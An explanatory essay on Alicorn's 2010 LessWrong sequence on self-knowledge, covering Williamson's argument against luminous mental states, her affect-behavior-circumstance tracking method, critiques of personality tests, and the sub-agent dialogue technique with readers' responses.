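# Alicorn's Luminosity sequence on LessWrong: self-knowledge as a skill

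## What Alicorn meant by luminosity, and why she thought it worth having

*Living Luminously* is a series of nine blog posts on self-knowledge, including an introduction, that Alicorn published on the website LessWrong between 17 March and 6 April 2010. It explains how to find out what goes on in one's own mind and how to use what one finds to change it. Alicorn treats this as a skill that people can improve, and she describes techniques she had tried on herself over several years.

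LessWrong was then a year old. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in early March 2009 as a community blog about human rationality and added essays he had written for an earlier group blog, Overcoming Bias. He arranged these into "sequences", the site's word for series of posts that build on one another and are read in order. Alicorn borrowed the form. She was already a familiar name on the site. The archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the same posts, has two others by her from late February 2010, and one of them, a caution about evolutionary psychology, drew more than 800 comments. In the same weeks, other people posted about akrasia, the Greek word for acting against one's own better judgment, as procrastinators do. The site therefore already had readers who wanted to change their own habits before she started.

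She had written the whole sequence before the first post went up, and let the posts out over three weeks. With the dates from the archive on GreaterWrong, they run:

- *Living Luminously* (17 March): introduction and index.
- *You Are Likely To Be Eaten By A Grue* (17 March): why anyone should want to be luminous.
- *Let There Be Light* (17 March): where to get a rough first estimate of oneself, from psychology, personality tests and friends.
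- *The ABC's of Luminosity* (18 March): how to correlate affect (feelings and thoughts), behavior and circumstance.
- *Lights, Camera, Action!* (20 March): how to look inward often enough to catch brief or rare mental events.
- *The Spotlight* (24 March): how to get thoughts out of one's head, label them and inspect them as if they were a stranger's.
- *Highlights and Shadows* (28 March): which parts of oneself to endorse and encourage, and which to repudiate and interrupt.
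- *City of Lights* (31 March): how to handle inner conflict by treating oneself as several agents.
- *Lampshading* (6 April): how to test a model of oneself, with the experiment rigged in one's favor.

Alicorn later added "bonus posts". *Ureshiku Naritai* (8 April) is about her own happiness, *On Enjoying Disagreeable Company* is about liking people on purpose, and *Seven Shiny Stories* (1 June) contains short fictional cases, each built on one technique. She suggests reading each story alongside its corresponding post, because several readers understood the sequence much better after reading the stories.

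### A state that one has and knows one has

Alicorn uses "luminosity" to mean self-awareness. A mental state is luminous if the person who has it knows that they have it. The state can be an emotion, a belief, a disposition, a memory or a quale (the felt quality of an experience, such as the way red looks). It can also be an "alief", a gut reaction that coexists with a contrary belief, such as the fear a film monster causes in someone who knows they are watching a film. A person is luminous to the degree that their mental states are.

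A mental state is luminous only if a person both has it and knows they have it. Anger that someone hasn't noticed isn't luminous, and neither is calm that someone sincerely but mistakenly reports. Alicorn counts what comes to mind when people ask themselves what is going on in their heads as luminous only if it is accurate, and she remarks that accuracy is not a trivial assumption.

Most of what Alicorn wants from luminosity goes beyond recognizing single mental states. She observes that many people can identify an individual mental event but still have great trouble explaining why their thinking unfolds as it does, or noticing how it has changed. With enough luminosity, a person can watch their thoughts and feelings interact, pick out the patterns, and predict what they will think, and therefore do, under various circumstances. The claims about oneself that yield these predictions amount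 to a self-model.

These are rather different abilities. Knowing that one is irritated may take only a glance inward. Knowing that one gets irritated on days without lunch takes a run of such days and some way of comparing them, and a housemate with a notebook could find it out too. So a good part of what Alicorn files under luminosity doesn't depend on any special inner access, which will matter when it comes to judging the method. (The word itself has faded. According to LessWrong's own wiki, later posts tend to speak of introspection.)

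### Williamson's argument

Alicorn took the word from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, the person concerned is in a position to know that it obtains. Someone in that position faces no obstacle to knowing it, and will know it if they consider the question. Williamson argues that almost no condition is luminous, though feeling cold and being in pain look like obvious candidates, since it is hard to see how someone could be in pain and be unable to know it. He is arguing against the old view that nothing in the mind is hidden from its owner.

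His argument starts with a person who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning this person attends closely to how cold or hot they feel. The morning lasts six hours, or 21.6 million milliseconds, and the change from one millisecond to the next is far too small for anyone to notice.

1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then at every moment when the person feels cold, they know that they feel cold. (They are in a position to know it, and they are considering the question.)
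2. Knowledge needs a margin for error. If the person knows at some moment that they feel cold, they are reasonably confident of it. One millisecond later they are almost exactly as confident, on almost exactly the same basis. If they no longer felt cold at that later moment, their confidence there would be misplaced, and confidence that goes wrong in so similar a case is not reliable enough to count as knowledge in the original one. So whoever knows at one moment that they feel cold must still feel cold at the next.
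3. Chain the two principles together. At dawn the person feels cold, so they know it; since they know it, they feel cold a millisecond later; since they feel cold then, they know that too. Repeat this up to noon, and the person feels cold at noon.
4. But at noon the person feels hot. One of the suppositions has to go. Williamson keeps the margin for error and drops luminosity. Hence at some moment in the morning the person feels cold without being in a position to know it.

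This looks like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, yet the heap eventually disappears. Williamson answers that his argument relies on a person's limited ability to tell neighboring moments apart, not on the vagueness of "cold", so it would still work if the word were given a perfectly sharp boundary.

The argument depends on the margin for error, which a defender of luminosity can dispute. Suppose that feeling cold consists partly in judging that one feels cold. Then the feeling and the judgment would end together, and confidence would never outlast the feeling. It is hard to say whether sensations are like that, but it seems more plausible for feeling cold than for being jealous, since a person can plainly be wrong about whether they are jealous.

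Williamson's argument threatens Alicorn's project less than it might seem to. She notes that he writes about being in a position to know, whereas she means actually knowing, and that he does not quite restrict himself to mental states and events. She does not mention a third difference. Williamson counts a kind of condition as luminous only if there are no exceptions, whereas Alicorn applies the term to a particular state of a particular person, and her luminosity comes in degrees and can be increased by practice. Williamson's argument allows the person freezing at dawn to know that they are cold, and by Alicorn's definition their coldness at that moment is luminous.

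In the introduction Alicorn calls herself "not (yet) perfectly luminous", but if Williamson is right, she can never become so. His argument applies most naturally to states that change gradually. On his reasoning, someone whose mood sinks slowly over a winter will be low for some period without being able to tell. The argument shows only that this period lasts at least a moment and sets no upper limit. Its length is what matters to anyone who wants to manage their moods, and logic alone can't determine it.

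People are already in a position to know much of what Alicorn wants them to learn about themselves, but they don't know it. Many people, for example, would realize they were angry as soon as somebody asked, but nobody asks and they don't ask themselves.

### Three reasons to want it

*You Are Likely To Be Eaten By A Grue* takes its title from Zork, a text adventure game of the late 1970s. A player who enters a dark place without a lamp gets a warning about the grue, a monster that lives in the dark and eats people. Luminosity is the lamp, but Alicorn never says what the monster is. She begins by conceding that people without luminosity mostly get by. They act on their emotions and beliefs directly, with little self-aware deliberation, and this rarely seems to get anyone killed. A person with a poor memory can write things down without ever learning how memory works. Her case for luminosity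 therefore rests on its benefits, and the post describes less danger than its title suggests.

The first benefit Alicorn mentions is that studying yourself is interesting. People are among the most complex things in the world, and every reader always has one to study, with a lifetime of accumulated likes, wants, beliefs and expectations. This will persuade people who already enjoy the subject, and Alicorn suspects there are many of them.

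She also thinks you can help other people treat you better by giving them an accurate account of yourself. Otherwise, in her view, friends and colleagues rely on a mixture of stereotype, projection from themselves, and guesses that they seldom update. She hates surprises, for example, and because she can explain in detail how this works in her, she can persuade people not to spring wrapped presents on her. Without the detail, they would go back to treating her like a generic person, who likes presents. Her argument assumes that the people around you are not hostile, since hostile people could use the same information to hurt or manipulate you.

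The example supports introspection less than it seems to. Replying to a reader under *The Spotlight*, Alicorn said that her dislike of surprises had always been obvious to her, and that serious introspection had revealed only the mental background to it. So luminosity contributed the explanation. A convincing explanation would stop the surprise presents whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy starts to matter when friends have to apply it to a new case, such as a surprise party or an unannounced visit.

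Her remaining reason, on which the rest of the sequence builds, is that self-knowledge shows where to intervene. In her example, someone keeps going from point A to point Z, dislikes Z, and knows nothing of the route. All they can do is try to stop dead just before Z. If they knew the letters in between, they might find it easy to get off at G or Q. To use an example that isn't Alicorn's, suppose a man snaps at his children every evening. Resolving not to snap is like trying to stop dead at Y. If he works out that the bad evenings follow a late meeting and a drive home spent going over it in his head, he can do something about the drive.

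The same goes for goals that a person keeps missing. They learn little from the failure alone, since the cause may be a trivial problem at one step along the way. Alicorn adds that people's faulty ideas about themselves are already changing them through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes, which people relieve by adjusting one to fit another. She thinks some self-modification happens regardless, so people can only choose whether to supervise it.

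She makes the point again with the example of a traveler waiting at baggage claim for a friend who promised a lift and has not come. Calling to shout that the traveler is at the airport helps only if the friend forgot. The friend may instead be stuck in traffic, detoured by a closed road, lost, or stopped by security guards at the parking lot. Each of these problems has its own remedy, and the traveler must know where the friend is to choose the right one. People who scold themselves for not working are similarly repeating the goal without finding out what is stopping them.

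The analogy is good, but generous to introspection. The friend can look out of the car window and report what is there, but skeptics doubt that a mind can report its own position as dependably. Alicorn's reasoning also needs some link in the chain to be easier to change than the last one, which will be true of some habits and perhaps not of others. A commenter soon added a benefit she leaves out, which is that someone who learns what makes them happy can do more of it without any self-modification.

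### Her evidence, and her warning

As evidence that she has the skill she teaches, Alicorn reports in *Living Luminously* that she has become better at managing her moods, breaking into some of the processes behind akrasia, and understanding why she does and feels what she does. She also gives reasons for thinking she is well above average.

Alicorn can ask people what seem to her perfectly easy questions about what they are thinking, and they cannot answer. When a reader asked for a diagnostic test, she had none, but she offered some sample questions. Am I in an unusual mood, where did it come from, and can I bring it on or end it on purpose? Why do I spend time with this person, and is that a good reason? Am I likely to do the thing I have agreed to do, and if not, what would make me? A ready answer to such questions is evidence of fluency but not of accuracy, because people can sincerely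 give a made-up reason as quickly as a true one. The question about agreed tasks is the exception, because anyone can check the answer by waiting to see whether the person does the task.

Her other grounds do concern accuracy. Once she has stopped adjusting a model of herself, her later behavior fits it "a majority of the time", and other people typically reach matching conclusions about her, "at least on some level". This evidence is relevant but thin. She doesn't tally her predictions or compare their accuracy with that of a friend's predictions, or of a simple guess that she will do what she did last time. Her own argument for luminosity weakens both checks a little further. If ideas about oneself change one's behavior even when they are faulty, her model may have caused some of the behavior that fits it. And if she explains to her friends how she works, as she recommends, their agreement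 is not fully independent.

She may still be right about herself, and she claims less for the method than for her own skill. She hopes that at least some of the techniques will help at least some people, but warns that her own results may not be typical. In a later exchange she described the sequence as mostly about herself and what works for her. She rates her earlier success in making other people more luminous as fairly good, but it had all come from live conversation, where she designed questions for each person. Readers of the posts would have to come up with the questions themselves.

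## Collecting evidence about oneself: outside sources, the ABCs and written records

In *Let There Be Light*, Alicorn advises readers to start with the outside view, which means treating yourself as one case among many and asking what is generally true of people, and then of people like you. The answer is a prior, the statistical term for an estimate you hold before collecting your own evidence. She argues that an untrained person's introspection is too biased to rely on at first, since people who think they are brilliant can write off five hundred mediocre performances as flukes.

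### Where the first estimate comes from

The broadest source is psychology. Alicorn says that knowing about biases sometimes lets her catch one as it happens. For example, she can often tell when she is about to succumb to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help if others are present. People have to learn about this effect from outside sources. The LessWrong post *The limits of introspection* reports that subjects in bystander experiments gave many reasons for not helping but didn't mention the other people.

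To narrow things down, she suggests personality tests such as Myers-Briggs, which sorts people into sixteen types, and the Big Five, which scores them on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. She also likes looser schemes such as "love languages", five ways in which people supposedly prefer to give and receive affection. She admits the tests aren't very reliable, and advises taking as many as you can stand, keeping what sounds right and dumping the rest.

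Honest friends can help too, but they probably overlook some faults because they like you, and they only see how you behave when they are around. Alicorn learns more from them by asking about particular occasions ("Was I over the line back there?") than about traits ("Am I a jerk?"). One reader who tried this found that broad questions had felt judgmental and left friends unable to think of an answer. Alicorn also shows friends logs of text conversations, with the other party's permission, and asks what they think.

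Each claim gathered in these ways needs checking. If a claim sounds right, Alicorn asks what it predicts and how she could test that. If it sounds wrong, she looks for an occasion, preferably a recent one, when her behavior contradicted it, and asks what small change would make it fit, such as replacing "rapid" with "meticulous". She warns against keeping claims because they sound good or rejecting them because they sound bad, since a narcissist doesn't become less of one by not believing it.

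### The dispute over personality tests

Several readers thought the tests were a poor place to begin. They pointed out that Myers-Briggs has a weak reputation among psychologists and that Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which Alicorn also alludes to, lacks empirical support. One suspected that Myers-Briggs was popular because of the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. Another reported that the profile for one Myers-Briggs type fitted with "freaky accuracy", as one would expect from the Barnum effect.

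The classic demonstration is Bertram Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what they took to be their own results. They had all received the same text, much of it from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. This is a serious problem for the advice to keep what sounds right, because a text that wasn't based on their answers sounded right to Forer's students. It's also awkward that Alicorn distrusts beginners' introspection but relies on it to decide what to keep.

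Alicorn replied by comparing the tests to an advice column. People who write to a columnist mostly want something to react to. If the columnist tells them to do X, they discover either that X is exactly what they want or that they can't bear it, and they might have reached the same decision if the columnist had said Y. Another reader, Morendil, described using Myers-Briggs in much the same way, as a "foil" for building a richer picture.

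The comparison works better for decisions than for traits. A person who recoils from advice learns something about what they want, but a person who agrees with a description of their character learns much less, because they can agree and be wrong. The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter if you go on to test it, so a bad questionnaire can suggest a good question, but so can a horoscope. A prior is supposed to be better than a random guess, so the reply justifies using the tests to find questions but not to make estimates.

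The Big Five can serve as both. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between Big Five traits and life outcomes. He confirmed 87% of them, typically at about three quarters of their original strength. These links hold across large groups but are weak guides to what one person will do on a given day. Since people fill in the questionnaire about themselves, the new information is mainly how their answers compare with everyone else's. That comparison is useful because it's hard to know from the inside whether one worries a lot or a normal amount.

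Love languages have less support from research. Emily Impett, Haeyoung Gideon Park and Amy Muise reviewed the studies in *Popular Psychology Through a Scientific Lens* (2024). They found that people tend to rate all five languages highly when they don't have to choose among them, and found no strong evidence that couples do better when partners use each other's preferred one. This undercuts Alicorn's worked example, in which she decides she is a "quality time" person, reads that distractions, postponed dates and failures to listen should especially hurt her, and asks herself whether they do. A partner who doesn't listen would hurt almost anybody. To test whether the label fits, she would have to ask whether this hurts her more than, say, a forgotten birthday present, and more than it hurts other people.

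Maria, in *Seven Shiny Stories*, annoys her friends by fishing for compliments. She notices that snappish remarks seem to hurt her more than they hurt others. When she later reads about love languages, she realizes "at once" that she is a "words" person. The earlier comparison is the useful evidence, and she could have explained it to her friends without the label.

### Affect, behavior and circumstance

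With a rough estimate in hand, the next job is to collect evidence of one's own. Alicorn thinks that nothing helps more than learning to correlate three things, which she calls the ABCs:

- **Affect** is what a person feels and thinks, including chains of reasoning and whatever has caught their attention. It is usually a mixture. Someone can be nervous about a performance review, delighted with a new purchase and irritated by a stubbed toe, all at the same time.
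- **Behavior** is what the person actually does.
- **Circumstance** is the time, the place, the company and recent events, together with the state of the body, such as hunger, illness or lack of sleep. Alicorn also puts the current activity here, so the boundary with behavior isn't sharp.

She considers circumstance the easiest of the three to observe. Some readers disagreed. One said that most of the variation in their pleasure came from social situations, where it is often unclear how things are going. Even hunger isn't always obvious. Another reader mentioned that people who give up dieting can take months to learn to tell whether they are hungry.

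Alicorn counts an intention as behavior only if the person was really moving to act and then either met an outside obstacle or learned something new. Even then, she gives it far less weight than a completed act. Plans cross people's minds constantly, so anyone who tries to count them will end up with a biased selection. Small obstacles also stop weak intentions much more often than strong ones. Suppose that in one month a woman thinks ten times about phoning her mother but phones only twice. Counting the thoughts would make her seem a devoted daughter, but she should expect to make about two calls next month.

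This may seem unfair to people whom bad luck has thwarted. Alicorn answers that if the thwarted plans reflect typical dispositions, the person will manage other acts of the same kind, and those will appear in the record. That is reasonable when a person has many chances to act and faces different obstacles, but not when the same obstacle stops them every time. For example, a keen traveler with no money will have a record of staying at home, which will predict their behavior well but may stop doing so if they inherit money.

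Each item can affect the other two, which makes six links:

- *Affect to behavior:* someone who is thinking about cheese goes and eats some.
- *Circumstance to behavior:* a driver can't step on a gas pedal that isn't there.
- *Affect to circumstance:* stress makes the body feel different, and other people react to a mood they can see.
- *Behavior to circumstance:* if you smash a window, you get a draft.
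- *Behavior to affect:* smiling can make a person happier, and people who act like a certain kind of person tend to become more like one.
- *Circumstance to affect:* a birthday cheers up someone who knows about it, while a lack of sleep spoils their mood even if they don't make the connection.

A reader asked whether affect changes circumstance except through behavior. Alicorn replied that much of the influence does work through behavior, but that emotion can also alter things like heartbeat without any voluntary act. Her claim about smiling was contentious, and psychologists later had trouble reproducing a famous version of the effect, in which people hold a pen in their teeth. Nicholas Coles and colleagues, in *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (2022), tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Deliberately posing a smile made people feel somewhat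 happier, but the results with the pen were inconclusive.

Three items allow only six directed links, and the ABC scheme includes them all, so no diary could refute it. It works less like a theory of the mind than a checklist for remembering that if two things go together, either might be causing the other.

Alicorn also wants readers to record emotions that fail to appear. If something sad has happened and you find neither sadness nor a physical sign of it, that is highly relevant, because it shows a way you differ from what is ordinarily assumed about people. Physical signs matter because you might be sad without noticing. One programmer replied that the total chaos of their room didn't bother them at all, although they were very precise about code and databases. If they had described themselves as liking order, their lack of irritation at the room would show where that description was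 wrong.

### Other ABCs

A reader of *Living Luminously* remarked that the method was better known as cognitive behavioral therapy. There is certainly a family resemblance, but the letters mislead, because therapists already had two ABC schemes in which they stand for other things. Albert Ellis, who developed rational emotive behavior therapy in the 1950s, used them for activating event, belief and consequence. Behavior analysts use them for antecedent, behavior and consequence. Suppose a man has texted a friend and got no answer:

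| | Alicorn | Ellis | Behavior analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Affect: he is hurt and can't stop thinking about it | Activating event: the friend doesn't answer | Antecedent: the phone is lying in front of him |
| B | Behavior: he keeps checking the phone | Belief: "He's dropped me" | Behavior: he checks the phone |
| C | Circumstance: it's late, and he is alone and tired | Consequence: he is hurt and sulks | Consequence: now and then he finds a message, which keeps him checking |

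Ellis held that the belief, more than the event, produces the distress, so the therapist disputes the belief. Behavior analysts hold that what follows an act makes it more or less likely to happen again. Alicorn doesn't say in advance which of her three items is to blame. The man might find that he minds unanswered messages only when he is tired, a pattern neither of the other schemes would directly prompt him to look for. But the other schemes include a next step to try, while with Alicorn's he has to work that out for himself.

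### The widget-maker's log

Alicorn asks readers to note cause and effect as well as correlation. She says they may need some guesswork after the fact until they are luminous enough to detect causes directly. Her example of Tony, in *Seven Shiny Stories*, shows how much guesswork this involves. Tony makes widgets and is too drained on most days to keep up with his quota, so he spends a week recording where he is and what he is doing when he feels drained and when he doesn't. The story contains no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

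| Day | Sleep the night before | Breakfast | Drained at 11 a.m. (0–10) | Widgets made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7.5 hours | yes | 2 | 52 |
| Tuesday | 7 hours | yes | 3 | 49 |
| Wednesday | 5 hours | no | 8 | 32 |
| Thursday | 5.5 hours | no | 7 | 35 |
| Friday | 4.5 hours | no | 9 | 29 |

On days with breakfast, Tony averages 2.5 for drainedness and makes about 50 widgets. Without it he averages 8 and makes 32. That is a big difference, and in the story it is the correlation he notices: he feels worst on days when he hasn't eaten breakfast. But he misses breakfast exactly when he has stayed up too late, hit the snooze button four times and had to rush out. Every day without breakfast is also a day after a short night. He could fill in this log for a year, and as long as the two always went together he couldn't tell which was wearing him out. (In this particular week, he might also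 just be tired by Wednesday.)

One drained day also tends to lead to another, because he works more slowly, comes home less physically tired and stays up later. In Alicorn's terms, a circumstance (too little sleep) changes his affect, which changes his behavior at work, which changes the state of his body in the evening, and he sleeps too little again.

In the story, Tony goes for long runs after easy days, takes melatonin, gets to sleep at a reasonable hour and eats a bowl of Cheerios. He arrives at work full of energy. This is a sensible way to fix the problem, since he wants to keep his job and each change is easy to make. But he has changed his exercise, sleep and breakfast at once, so he still doesn't know which changes he needs, or whether he can stop running if he gets sick of it.

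To find out, Tony has to separate sleep from breakfast. He can't easily make himself sleep badly, but he will have late nights anyway. He could pack a breakfast every evening and, on each morning after a short night, toss a coin to decide whether to eat it. After twenty such mornings, he would compare the ones with breakfast to the ones without. If he is at about 8 either way, skipping breakfast isn't the problem and he should work on his sleep. If he drops to 3 when he eats, carrying a sandwich would help nearly as much as the whole new routine. A result in between would suggest that both matter. He could also skip breakfast on a few mornings after sleeping well, in case skipping it matters only when he is rested. Since he knows whether he has eaten, his expectations could affect his ratings, so he should trust the widget count more.

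### Catching thoughts in time

Tony already knew that he felt drained, but many of the thoughts Alicorn wants readers to notice are too brief or too rare for them to know about already. *Lights, Camera, Action!* explains how to catch such thoughts. Someone whose mood varies with the seasons needs to observe it for at least a year. Five-second glimpses aren't enough either, because some trains of thought take a long time to unfold.

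Looking at a thought also changes it. A person who checks whether they are absorbed in a book has stopped reading. Alicorn therefore suggests getting some of the data from very recent memory, which has had less time to become distorted. She recommends a timer that goes off every half hour or so, or a habit of looking inward whenever somebody asks "What's up?" At each prompt, the person notes what is on their mind now and what has been on it recently.

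Philosophers often limit introspection in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introspection on a common definition reaches only one's present mental life, or perhaps also what is very close to it in time. You may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but not by introspection. Psychologists who study inner speech use the same technique with beepers. Scientific American's *Catching Ourselves in the Act of Thinking* describes a method in which volunteers write down what was in their minds just before a beep, and researchers interview them about it later. The beep can't disturb the thought because it comes afterward, but the volunteers still have to remember the thought, and memory can be wrong even over short intervals.

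Alicorn says you can't have too much data, though you can have too much from one kind of situation, which would unbalance the model. This is a reason to prefer random prompts to the ones she suggests, such as being asked "What's up?" Someone who relies on that question will learn little about how they feel alone. Dot, in *Seven Shiny Stories*, has a friend arrange text messages at random intervals. She finds that she enjoys television less than she thought, can't stand the person in the next cubicle, and thinks about her ex more than she would have admitted. If she had tried to recall these moments hours later, she would have made them part of some larger story.

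Random prompts often miss rare events, though. If a mood fills ten minutes of a sixteen-hour day, each prompt has roughly a 1% chance of landing in it. With ten prompts a day, a person would miss it for an entire week about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). For flashes of anger, making a note whenever one occurs works better.

Alicorn gives readers many things to keep track of at each prompt, and one of her questions is how thinking, in general, feels. Many readers said it was like talking to themselves, while others described films, or jamming concepts together like Lego bricks until something fits. One had expected to find mostly words but, on paying attention, found images and emotions that were gone almost before they could be noticed. Another found that observing a feeling always came with asking whether it was good enough. Anyone who does that will be tempted to record only the feelings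 they judge good enough.

### Reading one's own notes as a stranger's

Conclusions about one's thoughts are thoughts too, and they disappear just as easily. Alicorn writes in *The Spotlight* that a flash of unreasonable anger can last long enough to make her lash out, but pass before she sees how unreasonable it was. She therefore recommends recording thoughts in a lasting form. Writing works best for her, but a drawing or a song will also do. She thinks people who really can't do this can skip it, as long as they have tried for five or ten minutes.

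The notes need labels so that their author can tell when the same thing has happened twice. A person who recognizes a feeling can remember that it led them to say something they regretted last time. The names don't matter much. Alicorn, for example, offers "blortrath" for the feeling of having just dropped one's ice cream on the sidewalk. It helps to record which labels are similar, such as annoyance and fury, because what works for one may work for the other. Labels also let a person spot a new mood, which means that something in them or their surroundings has changed.

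The hardest part is then to read the notes as if someone else had written them, and to ask what you would think of this person if you knew nothing else, what they will do next, and what your second guess is. George, in *Seven Shiny Stories*, believes he is generous and a great family man. He types whatever comes into his head without deleting anything, and after each compliment to himself he adds times he acted otherwise, such as when he took three helpings of cake although there wasn't enough to go round, or missed his daughter's birthday. He puts the file away for a week before reading it.

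Morendil thought this kind of detachment was "freakishly hard" without much practice, and another reader suggested waiting a few weeks. But waiting doesn't recover what the writer left out. Alicorn hopes that writing will raise people's standards because it engages the habits they use to explain things to others, and others are harder to fool. One reader objected that notes written only for oneself skip the explanations, while notes written for a reader omit whatever that reader mustn't see, such as unkind thoughts about a friend.

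Alicorn's last question to the imaginary observer partly avoids this problem by asking how you could find out more about this person without relying on their own biased answers. One way is to look at things they wrote for some other purpose. Morendil had kept nearly all emails since 1997 and, on joining LessWrong as a self-described critic of rationality, searched them for the reasons behind that attitude. In 2004, Morendil had defined rational behavior much as people on LessWrong did, and had objected only to cruder versions of the idea.

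## Changing traits and testing the result

A person who keeps such records for a few weeks will find things they like about themselves and things they don't. In *Highlights and Shadows*, Alicorn asks readers to sort these into what they endorse and what they repudiate. A person endorses a thought or feeling if they like it, think it reflects their better traits, and want to keep having it and acting on it. They repudiate it if they dislike it, want to stop it from affecting what they do, and would change it or get rid of it if they could.

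### Deciding what to keep

A person can endorse a feeling without enjoying it. One reader passed on a story by a colleague, Dale Emery. Two carjackers had driven Emery around for half an hour with a gun to his head. A few days later he started shaking when a woman walked toward him in a parking lot, and then panicked at the thought that he would always be like this. He asked himself how he felt about being afraid, and found that he felt good about it, or endorsed it in Alicorn's terms, because it made sense to be watchful for a while.

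This is a judgment about one's own desires and feelings. Harry Frankfurt made the subject famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) with the example of an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to determine what he does. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, which doesn't explain why it should override the others. Alicorn would start from the person's larger goals and moral convictions, asking whether acting on a preference serves what they most want from life and whether a tendency pushes them toward what they believe is right.

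After that, she goes back to the records of affect, behavior and circumstance. She asks how the person feels when they satisfy the desire and when they don't, and whether going without it ruins their work. She also asks whether they can usually satisfy it and, if not, whether it would be easier to change the desire or the circumstances. One reader, who depended on their parents, wanted to stop worrying about what would happen when the support ended. When another asked whether they wanted to lose the worry or solve the money problem behind it, the first reader said either would do. They could use records to find out how often the worry spoils an evening, but not whether they ought to be worried.

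Penny, in *Seven Shiny Stories*, has several contradictions to settle. She is learning to control her anger but thinks some people deserve it, and she nags her boyfriend about the toilet seat although she is trying to stop. She repudiates the anger because it helps nobody, and the nagging because it doesn't work, though she still thinks she is right about the toilet seat. She also wants to eat better but loves pizza. She decides that life without it would be bleak, so she makes it her one official exception and works harder on the rest of her diet. This decision is more doubtful, because she would also say life would be bleak without pizza if she just didn't feel like giving it up. She can't tell the difference by thinking harder, but if the rest of her diet hasn't improved in a month or two, the exception was probably an excuse.

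Alicorn uses the results right away by telling people which of her emotions are "endorsed" or "non-endorsed", so that they don't have to guess or assume she approves of everything she feels. She advises against trying to be a "better person", since the habits of a particular brain are unlikely to match the conventional virtues. She thinks it works better to pick a thought that already occurs, find out what comes before it, and stop it there. She says less about how to encourage the traits one likes. Dot, who had learned from her text messages that she enjoys television less than she thought, starts keeping the remote under the book she is reading, so that she has to pick up the book first.

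One reader didn't want to take sides, and preferred getting to know the parts of their mind to enforcing one part's goals on another. They compared this to accepting their bisexuality instead of deciding which attractions to approve of. They had also written about 50,000 words of a novel and stopped. Friends diagnosed writer's block and suggested cures, but as far as the reader could tell, they just didn't want to write it anymore. Someone objected that if the novel served a goal that mattered more than a passing mood, giving up meant failing at that goal. The reader wasn't sure there had been a goal, and said that if they pushed themselves to name one, they would probably make it up. This is a problem for Alicorn's method, because a person who invents a life purpose will then sort their desires by the wrong standard.

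### Letting the parts argue

Alicorn suggests that people who are torn on a question treat each side as a separate person. In *City of Lights* she points to older versions of the idea, such as Plato's division of the soul into appetite, spirit and reason, and Freud's id, ego and superego. Readers can divide themselves however they like, into as many sub-agents as they can keep track of, and have them talk aloud, on paper or silently. She advises merging sub-agents that always agree.

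The person shouldn't script the conversation. Alicorn expects sub-agents to be surprising, and says that someone who steers the whole dialogue is only writing "self-insert fanfiction" about their own brain. She predicts that sub-agents won't lie to each other outright, though they may threaten, hide, or be ignorant about themselves. (One reader disagreed, and thought that catching such lies was among the most valuable results.)

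A person also shouldn't side against a part of themselves before they understand it. Alicorn gives the example of a personified Desire For Cake, which somebody has thwarted for years and which is now furious with Self-Restraint. If they take Self-Restraint's side while Desire For Cake is trying to talk about tiramisu, it will get angrier and find more devious ways to make them eat cake. They have to work with it until they understand it well enough to remove it. A person who scolds themselves whenever they think of cake never finds out why they want it. They might want comfort after a bad day, or they might just be hungry.

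It is hard to give every sub-agent a fair hearing. In Alicorn's story, Billy can't decide whether to spend a year studying in Australia. He names his sub-agents Clingyness, Adventurer, Academic, Obedience to Advisor and Fear of Spiders. Academic works out that his professor recommends staying only because Billy is her research assistant. Adventurer points out that the United States has black widows, so he wouldn't avoid spiders by staying home. Together they outvote Clingyness, and Billy buys the ticket. But he had half decided when he chose the names. If he had called Clingyness "Friends", it might have had more to say, and he never asks it what he would miss. One reader wondered whether anyone could imagine a satisfying ending in which Billy doesn't go to Australia.

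Other readers asked for evidence. Roko asked whether there was any peer-reviewed research, and how to tell whether the technique was like alchemy, which led to chemistry, or like astrology, which led nowhere. Alicorn had mentioned "data" from more than one outside source but gave no references. One of those sources, a 27-year-old man, then commented, introducing a dozen named parts and later adding more. He reported that his serious side had stopped shouting down the side that wanted to be happy, which did him good, but that several of the newer parts were causing him a lot of trouble. Alicorn replied that the technique works best on a specific problem, and that using many sub-agents, or using them all the time, tends to go with something being wrong. She almost always needs only two and has never needed more than six. She had said in the post that she didn't know how the exercise interacts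 with psychiatric conditions involving multiple personalities. One reader feared it might bring them on.

PJ Eby, who helps people with chronic procrastination, had a more basic objection. He thought a brain can play any role its owner can imagine, Darth Vader included, so a fluent speech by Desire For Cake is no sign that anything in the brain corresponds to that character. He compared such dialogues to talking to a chatbot when one could be reading its source code. He preferred to look for what the person expects to get from the behavior, such as status or safety, and ask whether the behavior provides it. He also thought that naming a part makes it easy to disown. Someone who pretends that "another agency" wants to surf the net can feel superior to it and go on surfing. But he allowed that people who write these dialogues have a good chance of occasionally stumbling on something useful.

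Readers who used the method mostly reported practical benefits. One made bargains between work and entertainment, kept them carefully, and found procrastination far easier to deal with. Another realized that a blunt, analytical part of themselves, called Green, took over when friends came with their troubles, and learned to soften its advice or warn the friend. This reader's dialogues could go on for hours, however. A third became more accepting of desires they weren't proud of, the opposite of what Eby feared.

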